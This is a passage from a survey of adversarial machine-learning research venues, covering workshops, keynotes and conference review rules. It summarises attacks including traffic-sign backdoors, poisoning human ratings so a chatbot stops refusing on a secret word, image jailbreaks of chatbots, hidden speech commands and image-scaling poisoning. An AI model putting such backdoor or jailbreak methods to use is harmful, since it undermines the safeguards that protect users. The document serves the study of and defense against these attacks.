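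These triggers existed only in the image files. To test a physical one, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. One photograph is weak evidence that the attack would work on a moving car, but an attacker who controls training can choose a trigger that cameras can capture easily.

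The backdoor also survived when a user adapted the network to Swedish signs. The user kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last ones on clean Swedish data. Accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. This lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9 to 68.3 percent.

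Adversarial examples exploit faults in a network trained without tampering, so better training might remove them. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even then, because neural networks are supposed to recognize particular features and treat them specially.

### The workshops that followed

The next table covers the main workshops up to 2024.

| Year | Workshop | Host | Organizers | Focus |
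|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Machine Learning and Computer Security | NIPS | Steinhardt, Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Liang, Song | Attacks, security products, formal definitions |
| 2018 | Security in Machine Learning | NeurIPS | Papernot, Steinhardt, Fredrikson, Chaudhuri, Tramèr | Links to verification and accountability |
| 2019 | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | ICML | Papernot, Tramèr, Bo Li and others | Real-world systems, a common framework for attacks |
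| 2020 | Towards Trustworthy ML | ICLR | Papernot, Tramèr, Troncoso, Carlini, Santurkar | Realistic threats, privacy, fairness |
| 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | ICLR | Xinyun Chen, Xie, Shafahi, Bo Li, Zhao, Goldstein, Song | Attacks together with AI safety |
| 2022–2024 | AdvML-Frontiers | ICML twice, then NeurIPS | Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Zhu, Wong and others | Theory and new uses of attacks, later models that handle images and text |
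| 2023 | Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning (BANDS) | ICLR | Xiangyu Zhang, Tao, Kaiyuan Zhang and others | Backdoors beyond image classifiers |
| 2023 | Backdoors in Deep Learning (BUGS) | NeurIPS | Doan, Saha, Goldstein and others | Harmful and useful backdoors |
| 2023 | Multi-Agent Security | NeurIPS | Mehta and others | Security among interacting AI agents |
| 2024 | Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS | Dianbo Liu and others | Safety of language and image generators |

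The organizers of TSRML, a 2022 workshop on trustworthy machine learning, compiled their own list, *Related Workshops*, which includes the workshops of 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021, several at computer vision conferences, and AISec, a security workshop. At least some organizers at machine learning conferences therefore regarded AISec as part of the same line of workshops.

### The complaint of 2020

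Papernot chaired the ICLR workshop of April 2020, with Florian Tramèr as co-chair and Nicholas Carlini among the other organizers. They had helped set the field's direction, but in ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) they criticized much of its research for focusing on well-defined problems because these were mathematically convenient, even though the results were hard to apply to threats against real systems.

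Their main example was the *Lp ball*. A researcher takes a picture x and allows the attacker any altered picture x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

The value of p determines how the researcher measures the change, and ε is the limit. With p = ∞, for example, no pixel value may change by more than ε, perhaps 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers can then all test defenses against the same attacker. But real attackers have other limits, like those on the disguised malicious program mentioned earlier. Even the Post-it note on the stop sign breaks this rule, because it changes a few pixels by much more than ε.

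The organizers called robustness inside the ball a "toy" problem, while conceding that it remained mostly unsolved after a great deal of work. That admission can be taken as a reason to continue, since a classifier that fails against tiny changes is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom, and a shared test at least shows which defenses fail. But the organizers argued that success would still leave most of the security problem open, and that real systems might be easier to protect than the general case.

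The organizers suggested, for instance, that a deployed classifier could store earlier inputs. The ZOO attack described earlier sends a huge number of nearly identical pictures, which a service that logs its queries might detect. A classifier could also fail gracefully by answering "cat or dog" when it cannot distinguish the two. The organizers invited known attacks on products in actual use, and work that used adversarial methods against harmful applications of machine learning, such as intrusive surveillance. They were willing to accept early ideas that performed worse than established techniques.

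Authors only partly responded. Judging by the titles, about ten of the sixteen accepted papers were still about the robustness of classifiers, mostly image classifiers, to small changes or noise. The others included an attack on software that detects machine-written text, a system for private analysis of genetic data, and a paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning by Kendra Albert, Bruce Schneier and two colleagues.

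### From image changes to deployed systems

The organizers' descriptions had started to move toward real systems before 2020. In the 2018 abstract *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, Papernot, Steinhardt and colleagues observed that most work covered a small set of applications and threat models. The following year, in ICML's *Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*, the organizers wanted to discuss systems in real use, mentioning content recognition, financial analytics and self-driving vehicles, and hoped to agree on a rigorous way to describe attacks.

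At ICLR in 2021, Chen, Xie and colleagues' workshop, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, added the AI safety community to the usual security and machine learning researchers. The organizers contrasted security research, which studies worst-case attacks, with safety research, which studies rules a system must never break, such as that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians. A few of the 50 papers were about safety, but image classifiers were still the usual subject. One of the two contributed talks introduced RobustBench, which ranks defenses against the small image changes that the previous year's organizers had called a toy problem.

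AdvML-Frontiers at first moved away from security. At ICML 2022, the organizers of *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* presented adversarial methods as a way to make models fairer, easier to explain and more robust. The best paper was about people who change their behavior in response to a model's decisions, as loan applicants might. None of the 53 accepted papers mentions a language model in its title.

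A year later, at least six of the more than 80 papers in the program published by ICML did. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave a talk on using altered pictures to jailbreak chatbots that accept images. The technique came from image classification, and companies were then releasing such chatbots to the public. Daniel Kang and colleagues applied standard attacks from computer security to language models. But most of the program was still on image classifiers, graphs and the theory of robust training.

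The two backdoor workshops of 2023 extended the idea behind BadNets. The organizers of ICLR's *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning* observed that many defenses worked only against particular types of backdoor. They also asked authors what backdoor attacks would cost in the real world, and whether they would work on tools that analyze software or detect intruders. At the NeurIPS workshop, Tramèr spoke about poisoning the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. An attacker who supplies some of the ratings can train the model to stop refusing requests that contain a secret word.

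The 2023 NeurIPS workshop *Backdoors in Deep Learning* also covered useful backdoors. Its organizers explained that a company can plant a trigger in its own model as a watermark. If a competitor's model responds to the same trigger, the company has evidence of copying.

NeurIPS also hosted the first Multi-Agent Security Workshop. Mehta (2023), in *[NeurIPS Workshop CFP] Multi-Agent Security Workshop*, announced the workshop and described security as the foundation of cooperation among AI agents, people and institutions. The workshop accepted opinion papers as well as technical ones, and invited philosophers and psychologists to submit.

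By 2024 generative models were the main subject. The AdvML organizers listed models that combine images and text first among the topics for *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) at NeurIPS. NeurIPS also had a workshop on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Liu (2024), in *[call for papers] Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, invited papers on the safety of language models and image generators. In 2025 ICLR hosted a workshop on trust in language models and their applications.

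Some workshops kept the older practice of requiring altered inputs to stay close to the originals. A workshop at ICML 2024 had one track on trustworthy agents and another in which contestants attacked models that take both images and text. Each altered input had to have a similarity of more than 0.9 to the original. Someone attacking a real chatbot has no such limit and can type or upload anything.

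Kolter's talks shifted with the field. After the 2017 prize for proofs about small image changes, Kolter spoke in 2020 on going beyond "provable" robustness and in 2023 on attacks against language models. A program posted by NeurIPS for a 2024 workshop on socially responsible language models lists a Kolter talk on progress and remaining challenges in making language models robust. Organizers had asked for work on deployed systems from 2018 to 2020, but the papers changed greatly only when researchers had chatbots to study, which were deployed systems that anyone could attack from a browser.

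### Competing for a room

A workshop at one of these conferences has no guaranteed place the following year. Its organizers, or a new group, must submit a proposal, which competes with proposals on every other subject in machine learning. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted fewer than a quarter of the valid proposals. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues wrote in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (2026) that competition had increased as the conference grew. Khoa Doan, one of the six people who signed the guidance, had helped run the 2023 backdoor workshop.

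NeurIPS (2026) set a June 6 deadline for workshop proposals and announced its choices on July 11. It suggested that workshops set a paper deadline of August 29 and required them to notify authors by September 29, for meetings on December 11 to 13. New organizers therefore had about seven weeks to publish a call and attract papers, then a month to review them. The conference provides a room, audiovisual equipment and some free registrations, but does not pay for speakers' travel.

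Organizers often look for outside money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, paid for the best paper award at the 2020 workshop. It recommended a further $3,000 for the 2021 workshop, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations*. That year's organizers announced prizes of $1,000 and $500 and several travel grants in ICLR's *Call for Papers* (2021). The Multi-Agent Security Workshop had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. These sums are small compared with the value of the unpaid time that organizers and reviewers contribute.

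### What non-archival papers allow and what they cost

Papers at these workshops are usually four to six pages long, plus references and appendices, and almost always non-archival, so an author can still publish the same result at a leading conference. Publishing it at AISec rules that out, and a paper at a leading conference would count for more with people who hire researchers.

All three prominent contributions to the 2017 workshop later appeared at other venues. Kolter and Wong's defense was presented at ICML in 2018. So was Anish Athalye and colleagues' method for making adversarial examples that keep working from different angles, which had been the subject of the workshop's demonstration. An IEEE journal published an extended version of BadNets in 2019.

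The process is also fast. The 2020 organizers accepted submissions until February 12 and planned to send decisions on February 25. In 2017, authors could submit as late as November 6 and present on December 8. Reviewers cannot check experiments thoroughly in two weeks. In the 2017 *Call for Papers*, the organizers said they would decide mainly by relevance to the workshop, and would also consider novelty and scientific quality for technical papers.

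Workshops attract more people when it is easy to take part. The 2022 and 2023 editions of AdvML-Frontiers each accepted more papers than AISec received in any year up to 2018. Short formats also suit newcomers and unfinished ideas. The 2020 paper on fooling text detectors had one author, Maximilian Wolff of Viewpoint School, a secondary school in California. In 2022, AdvML-Frontiers created a "Blue Sky" track for ideas, with submissions of up to two pages and no results required.

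Workshops have different rules on earlier and simultaneous publication. The 2017 workshop had an "encore" track for papers already published elsewhere, so that security researchers could show finished work to a new audience. The organizers in 2020 and 2021 refused anything already published. Both backdoor workshops allowed authors to submit the same paper to several places at once. At two NeurIPS workshops in 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues presented their failed attempts to find image jailbreaks that transfer between models. Repeat presentation gives a result more readers, but anyone who measures the field by counting workshop papers will count some work two or three times.

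These workshops are less well documented than AISec. ACM keeps every AISec paper in its library, while the papers and programs of most of these workshops are on websites that organizers set up for a single event. The public NeurIPS pages for the 2017 and 2018 workshops list the organizers and include an abstract, but not the schedule. A reader who finds a workshop paper also has to check whether a later version exists and whether it contains corrections.

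The workshops have no standing committee, so nobody has to check whether each one achieved what its organizers wanted. The organizers in 2017, 2019 and 2021 all promised, in the same words, to "chart out important directions for future work and cross-community collaborations". Bo Li and Dawn Song helped run the 2017 and 2021 workshops, so some organizers returned, and the text was apparently reused. But no later group had a duty to report whether the 2019 workshop had produced its common framework for attacks.

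AdvML-Frontiers came closest to being a permanent workshop. Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Dongxiao Zhu and Eric Wong helped organize all three editions, and the workshop hosted an award for young researchers that began in 2021. But the organizers had to apply for a place each time, and in 2024 they moved the workshop from ICML to NeurIPS.

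## The Deep Learning and Security Workshop at IEEE S&P

Security researchers started another regular meeting, the Deep Learning and Security Workshop (DLS), less than six months after the 2017 NIPS workshop. It first met on May 24, 2018, in San Francisco, alongside IEEE S&P. AISec, the older security workshop, had already met ten times and took papers on any kind of AI, while DLS was specifically for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

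### The first edition

Nikolaos Vasiloglou of Symantec chaired the workshop, and Roberto Perdisci of the University of Georgia and Georgia Tech chaired the program committee, which included Battista Biggio, Benjamin Rubinstein, Nicolas Papernot and Bo Li. Dawn Song and Ian Goodfellow were on the steering committee. Many of these people had also been involved in the earlier workshops.

The organizers' call for papers was mostly about deep learning as a security tool. In IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018), they asked, for example, whether neural networks could improve malware analysis. Only one of their seven questions mentioned adversaries, and it was about whether deep learning would cope with them better than older methods did. Many researchers who submitted papers were more interested in deep learning as a target. Two of the three keynotes and at least nine of the 21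 accepted contributions were about adversarial examples. By 2019 the organizers had rewritten the call to give both subjects equal weight.

The 21 contributions were 19 full papers and two extended abstracts. The organizers mentioned a large number of submissions but gave no figure, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The full papers went into IEEE's proceedings, while the extended abstracts were left out and could be published elsewhere in longer form. DLS therefore combined AISec's archival custom with the non-archival custom of the machine learning workshops.

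S&P had six workshops in 2018, and DLS was the only new one. *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018* (Ciocarlie, 2018) estimated its attendance at 153. The other five had between 16 and 52 people each, and DLS drew almost half of the total.

### Hidden commands in speech

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner won the best paper award for attacks on speech recognition. Earlier researchers had mostly altered pictures, but Carlini and Wagner slightly changed a recording of someone speaking so that a program would transcribe it as a completely different sentence of the attacker's choice.

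Their target was DeepSpeech, an open-source program from Mozilla. It divides a recording into 50 short frames per second and estimates, for each frame, the probability of every letter and of a blank. It then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. "HH-E-LL-LLOO", for instance, becomes "HELLO". The same sentence can therefore come from a huge number of frame sequences, and the attacker does not care which one the program finds. Carlini and Wagner used a measure of error, ℓ, that takes all these sequences into account, and looked for a change δ to the recording x that minimizes

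‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

Here t is the sentence the attacker wants, and c weights the error against the size of the change. They also limited the loudness of δ. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the limit and searched again, until they could find no quieter solution.

They tried this on 100 recordings with ten target sentences each, and it worked every time. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its peak amplitude was about 3 percent of the speech's. Since the program outputs at most one character per frame, an attacker can insert up to 50 characters per second, much faster than anyone talks.

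The attacker needed full access to the program, and the altered recording had to reach it as a file. The attack failed if someone played the recording through a loudspeaker, so this version of the method could not be put to its most alarming use, hiding commands to phones in a song on the radio.

### Evans on definitions

David Evans of the University of Virginia gave the last keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). He argued that security researchers had thousands of years of experience with the problem, and his first example was the Trojan horse. The Trojans classified the horse as a gift, but it contained an invading army. Similarly, a detector classifies a disguised malicious program as harmless, but the program still does its damage.

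Evans turned this into a definition. An input x′, made from an original x, is an adversarial example if

f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x)

where f is the classifier, t the label the attacker wants, and B the behavior that matters. Apart from B, x′ need not resemble x at all. Evans called this the "oracle" definition, because it depends on an outside authority, or oracle, that knows the true behavior.

Most researchers who work on images use a different definition, which Evans named after Biggio:

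f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Δ is a simple measure of distance, as in the Lp ball described earlier. The definition assumes that a small change never alters what a picture really shows.

Evans had three objections to this definition. One was that every classifier with boundaries between its classes has adversarial examples in this sense, since an input near a boundary can always cross it. Real images have thousands of dimensions, unlike the usual drawing of a few dots near a line, and Evans said that with so many dimensions every image is near the boundaries of all the classes. He also objected that the limit ε restricts attackers in a very unnatural way.

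The last objection was that the definition treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable, although some are much harder to find than others. Evans illustrated this with ZOO, the query-based attack from the 2017 AISec workshop. On a standard set of small color pictures, it needed 60,378 queries on average, but only 15,795 for the 20 easiest pictures. The attack failed on at least one picture even after the 256,000 queries Evans allowed. An attacker who needs just 20 successes can look for easy pictures. Choosing them by a simple rule took 1.3 times the minimum number of queries, compared with 3.86 times for choosing at random. A defender who reports only the average number of queries will therefore overestimate how safe the system is.

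The oracle definition is practical only when somebody can supply the oracle, which is feasible for malware. Evans described an experiment with Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi that started with 500 malicious PDF files. Their program randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of a file, often using pieces of harmless PDFs. It opened each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on an isolated machine to check whether it still behaved like the original. Variants that had lost their malicious behavior received a score of minus infinity. The others scored higher the more harmless the detector rated them, and the program kept the highest-scoring variants and altered them again. A single insertion was enough to disguise 162 of the 500 files.

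Making the detector stricter did not stop the program, which still found variants that passed. Hiding the detector's numerical score would not stop a later version of the attack, which needed only a yes-or-no answer. Evans compared such fixes to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Evans argued that defenders should start from what the attacker wants and can do, instead of trying to stop one particular attack.

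For pictures, the oracle is human perception, and no program can consult it millions of times. This is probably the main reason researchers kept using distance. Evans sorted the workshop's contributions and found six that used the distance definition, including Carlini and Wagner's, and three that used the oracle definition. Seven were about building classifiers or software, and five were not yet online.

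Evans's own group had also relied on small distances. Its "feature squeezing" defense simplifies a picture, such as by reducing the number of gray levels, and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. If they differ a lot, someone has probably tampered with the picture. On handwritten digits, the defense caught 98.2 percent of adversarial examples, with false alarms on fewer than 4 percent of ordinary digits. When attackers knew about the detector and could change the picture as much as they liked, they succeeded up to 68 percent of the time. Evans half-jokingly offered a "vacuous" conjecture that some way of squeezing will detect any attack that keeps its changes small. If that is true, a good result against small changes is little evidence that a defense will stop other attackers.

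Evans also compared the standards of three fields, and Carlini (2021) used the comparison in a later talk. Cryptographers want an attack to succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. For ordinary computer systems, the figures are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million). In adversarial machine learning, researchers were content with defenses that failed half the time and considered a defense broken when it failed every time.

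### Carlini on progress

Carlini gave a keynote the following year. In the abstract, published by IEEE, Carlini wrote that the field was undeniably making progress, though progress was hard to measure, and that both attackers and defenders could go faster.

In the slides for *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasted two lines of research. Image generators had advanced in three years from the first such systems of 2014 to the far more realistic ones of 2017. Carlini then compared a 2013 paper on evasion attacks with one from 2019 and called the change over those six years "less impressive". The slides also listed defenses published at S&P in 2016, ICLR in 2017, CCS in 2017 and ICLR in 2018, each marked "broken". Security and machine learning reviewers had both accepted such papers, and Carlini's own attacks had defeated several of the defenses.

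The comparison is a little unfair to people who work on defenses. Anyone can see that one generated face looks better than another, but nobody can judge a defense by looking at it, and its score can collapse years later when somebody tries harder to break it. But that difficulty supports Carlini's point that the field needed better ways to measure progress.

Carlini returned in 2024 with a talk called "We are not prepared". In the abstract in IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024), Carlini observed that after a decade of work, no classifier was as accurate on handwritten digits under attack as LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, is on ordinary ones. Attacks had become much more practical, while defenses had improved considerably less. Carlini complained that top conferences "like S&P", which hosts the workshop, continued to accept defenses that were obviously incorrect.

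### Triggers that appear when an image shrinks

The third edition, in May 2020, had 11 papers. IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020) lists one by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, who interviewed 28 organizations and found that they generally lacked the means to protect their machine learning systems. Another, by Erwin Quiring and Konrad Rieck of TU Braunschweig, removed a weakness of the backdoor attacks described earlier, which is that a person looking through the training data can spot a white square on a stop sign, especially if the label is wrong.

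Quiring and Rieck made use of the fact that neural networks usually take small pictures of a fixed size, so software has to shrink larger ones first. Some common methods of shrinking ignore most of the picture. Going from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256, the simplest method keeps one pixel in 16 and throws away the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels survive can change only those. In symbols, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a large picture S such that

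‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖_∞ ≤ ε

where T is the small picture that the network should receive. Other researchers had already used this trick to fool finished classifiers, and Quiring and Rieck applied it to training data.

With a backdoor, the full-size picture shows an ordinary stop sign, and the square appears only after shrinking. They also used scaling to hide a kind of poisoning in which the labels are correct. The attacker wants the network to mistake a certain dog for a cat, so he faintly blends the dog into several training pictures of cats. Normally a careful observer could see the dog, but here the large pictures show only cats, and the blend appears when the software shrinks them.

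Backdoors and poisoning worked as well with this disguise as without it. Quiring and Rieck also designed an adaptive attack that evaded the existing methods for detecting manipulated scaling. The attacker must know the network's input size and scaling method, but many developers use the same few software libraries.

In this case, researchers found effective defenses. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020), presented at USENIX Security, described a defense designed to prevent every variant of the scaling attack and tested it against adaptive attackers. The methods in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reliably detected attacks that changed the whole scaled picture, even when the attacker adapted, and did well when only small parts had changed. The weakness was in a simple, well-understood step before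 the network, which is much easier to repair than the network itself.

### Later editions and the new name

The next table gives the size of each edition except the second. Most of the figures come from the workshop programs, including IEEE's *4th Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2021) and its page for the fifth edition (2022).

| Year | Full papers | Extended abstracts | Keynote speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
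| 2018 | 19 | 2 | Song, Goodfellow, Evans |
| 2020 | 11 | – | Brendel, Farid |
| 2021 | 6 | – | Afroz, Vechev |
| 2022 | 4 | – | Carlini, Oprea |
| 2023 | 10 | – | Cavallaro, Wong |
| 2024 | 9 | 6 | Zhao, Wagner, Carlini |
| 2025 | 10 | 6 | Wagner, Tian, Singhal |

The workshop never again had as many papers as in its first year. The pandemic may explain part of the decline, since the 2021 edition took place online. By 2022 the organizers had only four papers and filled the day with two keynotes and two panels.

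Some keynote speakers had tested academic ideas on real products. Sadia Afroz, who worked at the antivirus company Avast and a research institute in Berkeley, reported in 2021 that attacks designed for pure machine learning models failed to evade commercial antivirus software. In 2024 Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago discussed Glaze, which uses adversarial changes to protect artists from programs that imitate their style. Artists had downloaded it more than 2.6 million times, and Zhao admitted that the developers had made wrong assumptions about threats and what users wanted.

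The workshop added "Privacy" to its name in 2023, when its program was titled IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023), or DLSP. It was still "Deep Learning and Security" in the 2022 list of S&P workshops, though the organizers had already held panels on privacy in 2021 and 2022. The 2023 edition was the first after the release of ChatGPT. Eric Wong, who had shared the defense prize at NIPS in 2017, spoke about "adversarial prompting", and a panel discussed generative AI.

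In 2024 the organizers brought back extended abstracts, now three pages long, and allowed authors to submit the same work elsewhere at the same time. Ant Research funded prizes of $1,500 for the best paper and $1,000 for the best abstract.

### Two contributions from 2025

IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025) includes a full paper by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich on *membership inference*, or finding out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A novelist might want to know this about a book. To test a method, researchers need some texts that were in the training data and some that were not. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers often used older web pages for the first group and pages written after the model's training for the second.

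Das and colleagues showed that this makes the test worthless. If a page mentions an event from last month, anyone can tell that it belongs to the second group without using the model. The researchers built "blind" attacks that used only clues such as dates and typical words, and on eight published datasets these attacks beat the best methods that did use the model. The published scores therefore gave no evidence that the models were leaking anything. A fair test would draw both groups at random from the same collection, which usually requires a model with public training data.

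The other contribution was an extended abstract by Javier Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". They argued that the move from image classifiers to language models had worsened the field's existing problems in three ways.

The problems are less clearly defined. Everyone can agree on whether a small image change stayed within ε and changed the label, but people disagree about whether a jailbroken chatbot's answer is really harmful. The problems are also harder to solve, because the attacker can type anything and the model can do far more than choose a label. Defenses are harder to evaluate too. Automated attacks work less well on text than on images, so a defense may survive all of them and then fail against a patient person. Companies also change or withdraw their models, which prevents other researchers from repeating an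 experiment. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might produce little meaningful progress.

Carlini and Tramèr had helped organize the 2020 ICLR workshop that complained of "toy" problems. Five years later researchers were studying real systems, but they no longer had a problem on which they could measure success. The two positions are compatible, but together they imply that researchers must choose between working on important problems and working on precisely defined ones.

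One response is to stop relying on the model to resist attacks. Yuan Tian of UCLA argued in a 2025 keynote that most security guidance covers individual components, while attackers exploit the connections between them. The information-flow control that Boris Köpf discussed at AISec in 2026 is based on the same reasoning. Rando and colleagues' pessimism applies less to such measures because researchers can state a fixed rule precisely and check whether it holds.

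### SAGAI

Another S&P workshop, Secure Agents for Generative Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI), took this approach as its main subject. It met on May 15, 2025, the same day as DLSP. Earlence Fernandes, John Mitchell and Somesh Jha organized it with Khawaja Shams and Mihai Christodorescu, both of Google. They explained on the workshop's page (IEEE, 2025) that an agent combines a model with databases, tools and other ordinary software, and that its security problems "can be addressed only in a holistic manner". The topics in SAGAI's 2024 *Call for Papers* had already included protection against prompt injection, safe tool use and multi-agent systems.

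The 2025 edition of DLSP seems to have been the last. IEEE's list of workshops for the 2027 symposium in Montreal includes SAGAI but not DLSP. The list may be left over from 2026, because it includes the twelfth workshop on language-theoretic security, which LangSec (2026) dates to May 21, 2026. In that case, DLSP is missing from the 2026 workshops. S&P workshops compete for places, and according to IEEE's *Call for Workshops*, the 2026 symposium had room for at most seven.

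SAGAI has taken over only part of DLSP's role. Both workshops invited papers on prompt injection and the security of agents, which researchers can now submit to SAGAI. But DLSP also accepted papers on detecting malware and phishing, poisoning image classifiers, and training a model jointly without sharing data. These topics fall outside SAGAI's stated subject. Among the security workshops, AISec still accepts papers on all of them.

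## How security and machine learning conferences review papers

All seven leading conferences rely on volunteer reviewers and use double-blind review. They differ in how often authors can submit, how much authors can change after seeing the reviews, and how much of the process is public.

### The rules for 2026 and 2027

Conference chairs can issue a *desk rejection* before anyone reviews a paper, usually because it breaks a rule or is off topic. The security conferences also use *early rejection* after a first round of reviews, so that reviewers can concentrate on papers with a chance of acceptance. Authors whose papers remain may reply to the reviewers in a *rebuttal*. *Artifacts* are the code, data and other material that people need to check a result.

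The table compares the four security conferences with ICLR, the machine learning conference with the most open review process. It is based on the 2027 rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, NDSS and ICLR, on USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), and on the CCS *Call for Papers* for 2026.

| | S&P 2027 | USENIX Security 2027 | NDSS 2027 | CCS 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
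|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines per year | 2 (in 2026) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Length of main text | 13 pages | 13 pages | 13 pages | 12 pages | 9 pages, 10 after reviews |
| Early rejection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authors' reply | Rebuttal, sometimes interactive | One-week rebuttal | Rebuttal and discussion | Rebuttal of 3–4 days | Two-week public discussion |
| Revision before the final decision | No | Small changes | Major or minor | Minor | Authors may revise during discussion |
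| Return after rejection | One year after submission | Not in the same edition | Not in the same edition | Not in the same edition | Next edition |
| Published reviews | Summary, accepted papers only | No | No | No | All papers |
| Ethics statement | Required | Recommended | Optional | Required if concerns exist | Recommended |
| Artifacts at submission | Strongly encouraged | Required, or a reason | Not required | Required, or a reason | Encouraged |
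| Papers per author | 6 per cycle | 7 per cycle | 6 per cycle | 7 per cycle | 20 |
| Use of AI | Disclose and justify | Allowed, authors answer for it | Disclose, except light editing | Disclose | Required section |

NeurIPS and ICML resemble ICLR in most of these respects. Each has one main deadline a year and lets authors answer their reviews. In recent years NeurIPS has published the reviews of accepted papers and let authors choose whether to publish the reviews of rejected ones. NeurIPS gave its 2026 reviewers four weeks, from May 29 to June 25. ICML adopted its advice on good reviewing from NeurIPS.

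S&P has the strictest waiting period. A rejected paper cannot be resubmitted there until a year after its original submission, so authors who submitted to the 2026 symposium on June 5, 2025 and were rejected on September 9 could not use the November deadline. A rewritten paper is still barred if a reviewer could summarize it in much the same way as the original. Authors can send a rejected paper to another conference immediately, though, and the four security conferences together have eight deadlines a year.

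S&P also publishes a *meta-review* of up to 500 words with every accepted paper. It gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns. Authors can print a reply to a concern or revise the paper to address it. If the revision addresses the concern, a committee member called a shepherd removes it from the meta-review. Readers of the published paper may therefore learn if reviewers doubted that a defense would survive a stronger attack.

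ICLR publishes every review while the discussion is still going on, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. After the decisions, it reveals who wrote rejected and withdrawn papers. In a blog post on its 2027 policies, ICLR argued that people who ask others to review a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome.

### What the conferences ask of attack and defense papers

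Three of the security conferences have written rules specifically for machine learning papers, partly to keep some of them out. USENIX's 2026 *Announcement and Call for Papers* required papers on the security of machine learning to include a threat model covering the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper on robustness needed "a clear security flavour", meaning an adversary who deliberately causes the errors. A classifier that copes better with blurred photographs was out of scope unless an attacker had blurred them.

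CCS asks for the same four points and adds that the threat model must be plausible in practice. Its chairs want evaluations linked to that threat model, and attacks that work on more than one model. They exclude theory with no practical lesson for security and "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". The second exclusion would cover a paper that only lists 40 prompts that jailbroke a chatbot.

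NDSS is the most wary of machine learning papers. A subcommittee checks whether papers fit the conference and may desk-reject those whose main contribution is to AI or machine learning. The list of topics includes the security of systems based on machine learning, so authors have to show that they are writing about the system.

In its 2026 guide, ICLR told reviewers to ask what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds valuable new knowledge. ICLR gives no special instructions for attacks and defenses, and the guide does not mention threat models. A reviewer could still object that a defense was tested only against weak attacks, because such tests would not support the claim that it is secure.

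The guide also excuses authors from comparing their work with papers published in the previous two months or available only as preprints. This is reasonable for most subjects, since nobody can keep up with every new paper. It is less suitable for papers on defenses, because an attack can break a defense even if the attack hasn't been peer reviewed.

### One defense at two conferences

Suppose two researchers have invented a defense for image classifiers. Their software shifts each picture by a small random number of pixels and smooths it slightly before classifying it. Under a common attack that can make small changes to every pixel, the classifier gets 5 percent of a standard set of pictures right without the defense and 70 percent with it. The researchers have to choose between NDSS and ICLR, because neither accepts a paper that is under review elsewhere.

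For NDSS, they present the defense as protection for an online marketplace that uses a classifier to block pictures of banned goods. They submit on August 19, 2026. On September 25 they learn that the paper has passed the first round and see its reviews. One reviewer asks who the attacker is, since a seller of banned goods could add a border or a sticker to a picture and would not need to make the change too small to notice. Another asks how many pictures a seller can upload before the marketplace closes the account, and whether the defense works on a real moderation service.

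A third reviewer asks for an adaptive attack. The original attack ignored the random shifts, so its changes were often in the wrong place. An attacker who knows about the shifts can average over them:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(f(Tᵢ(x′)), y)

Here x′ is the altered picture, Tᵢ is one random shift followed by smoothing, f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the classifier's error. The gradient g shows which changes increase the error on average over n shifts, perhaps 30. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea to make objects that fooled classifiers from many angles.

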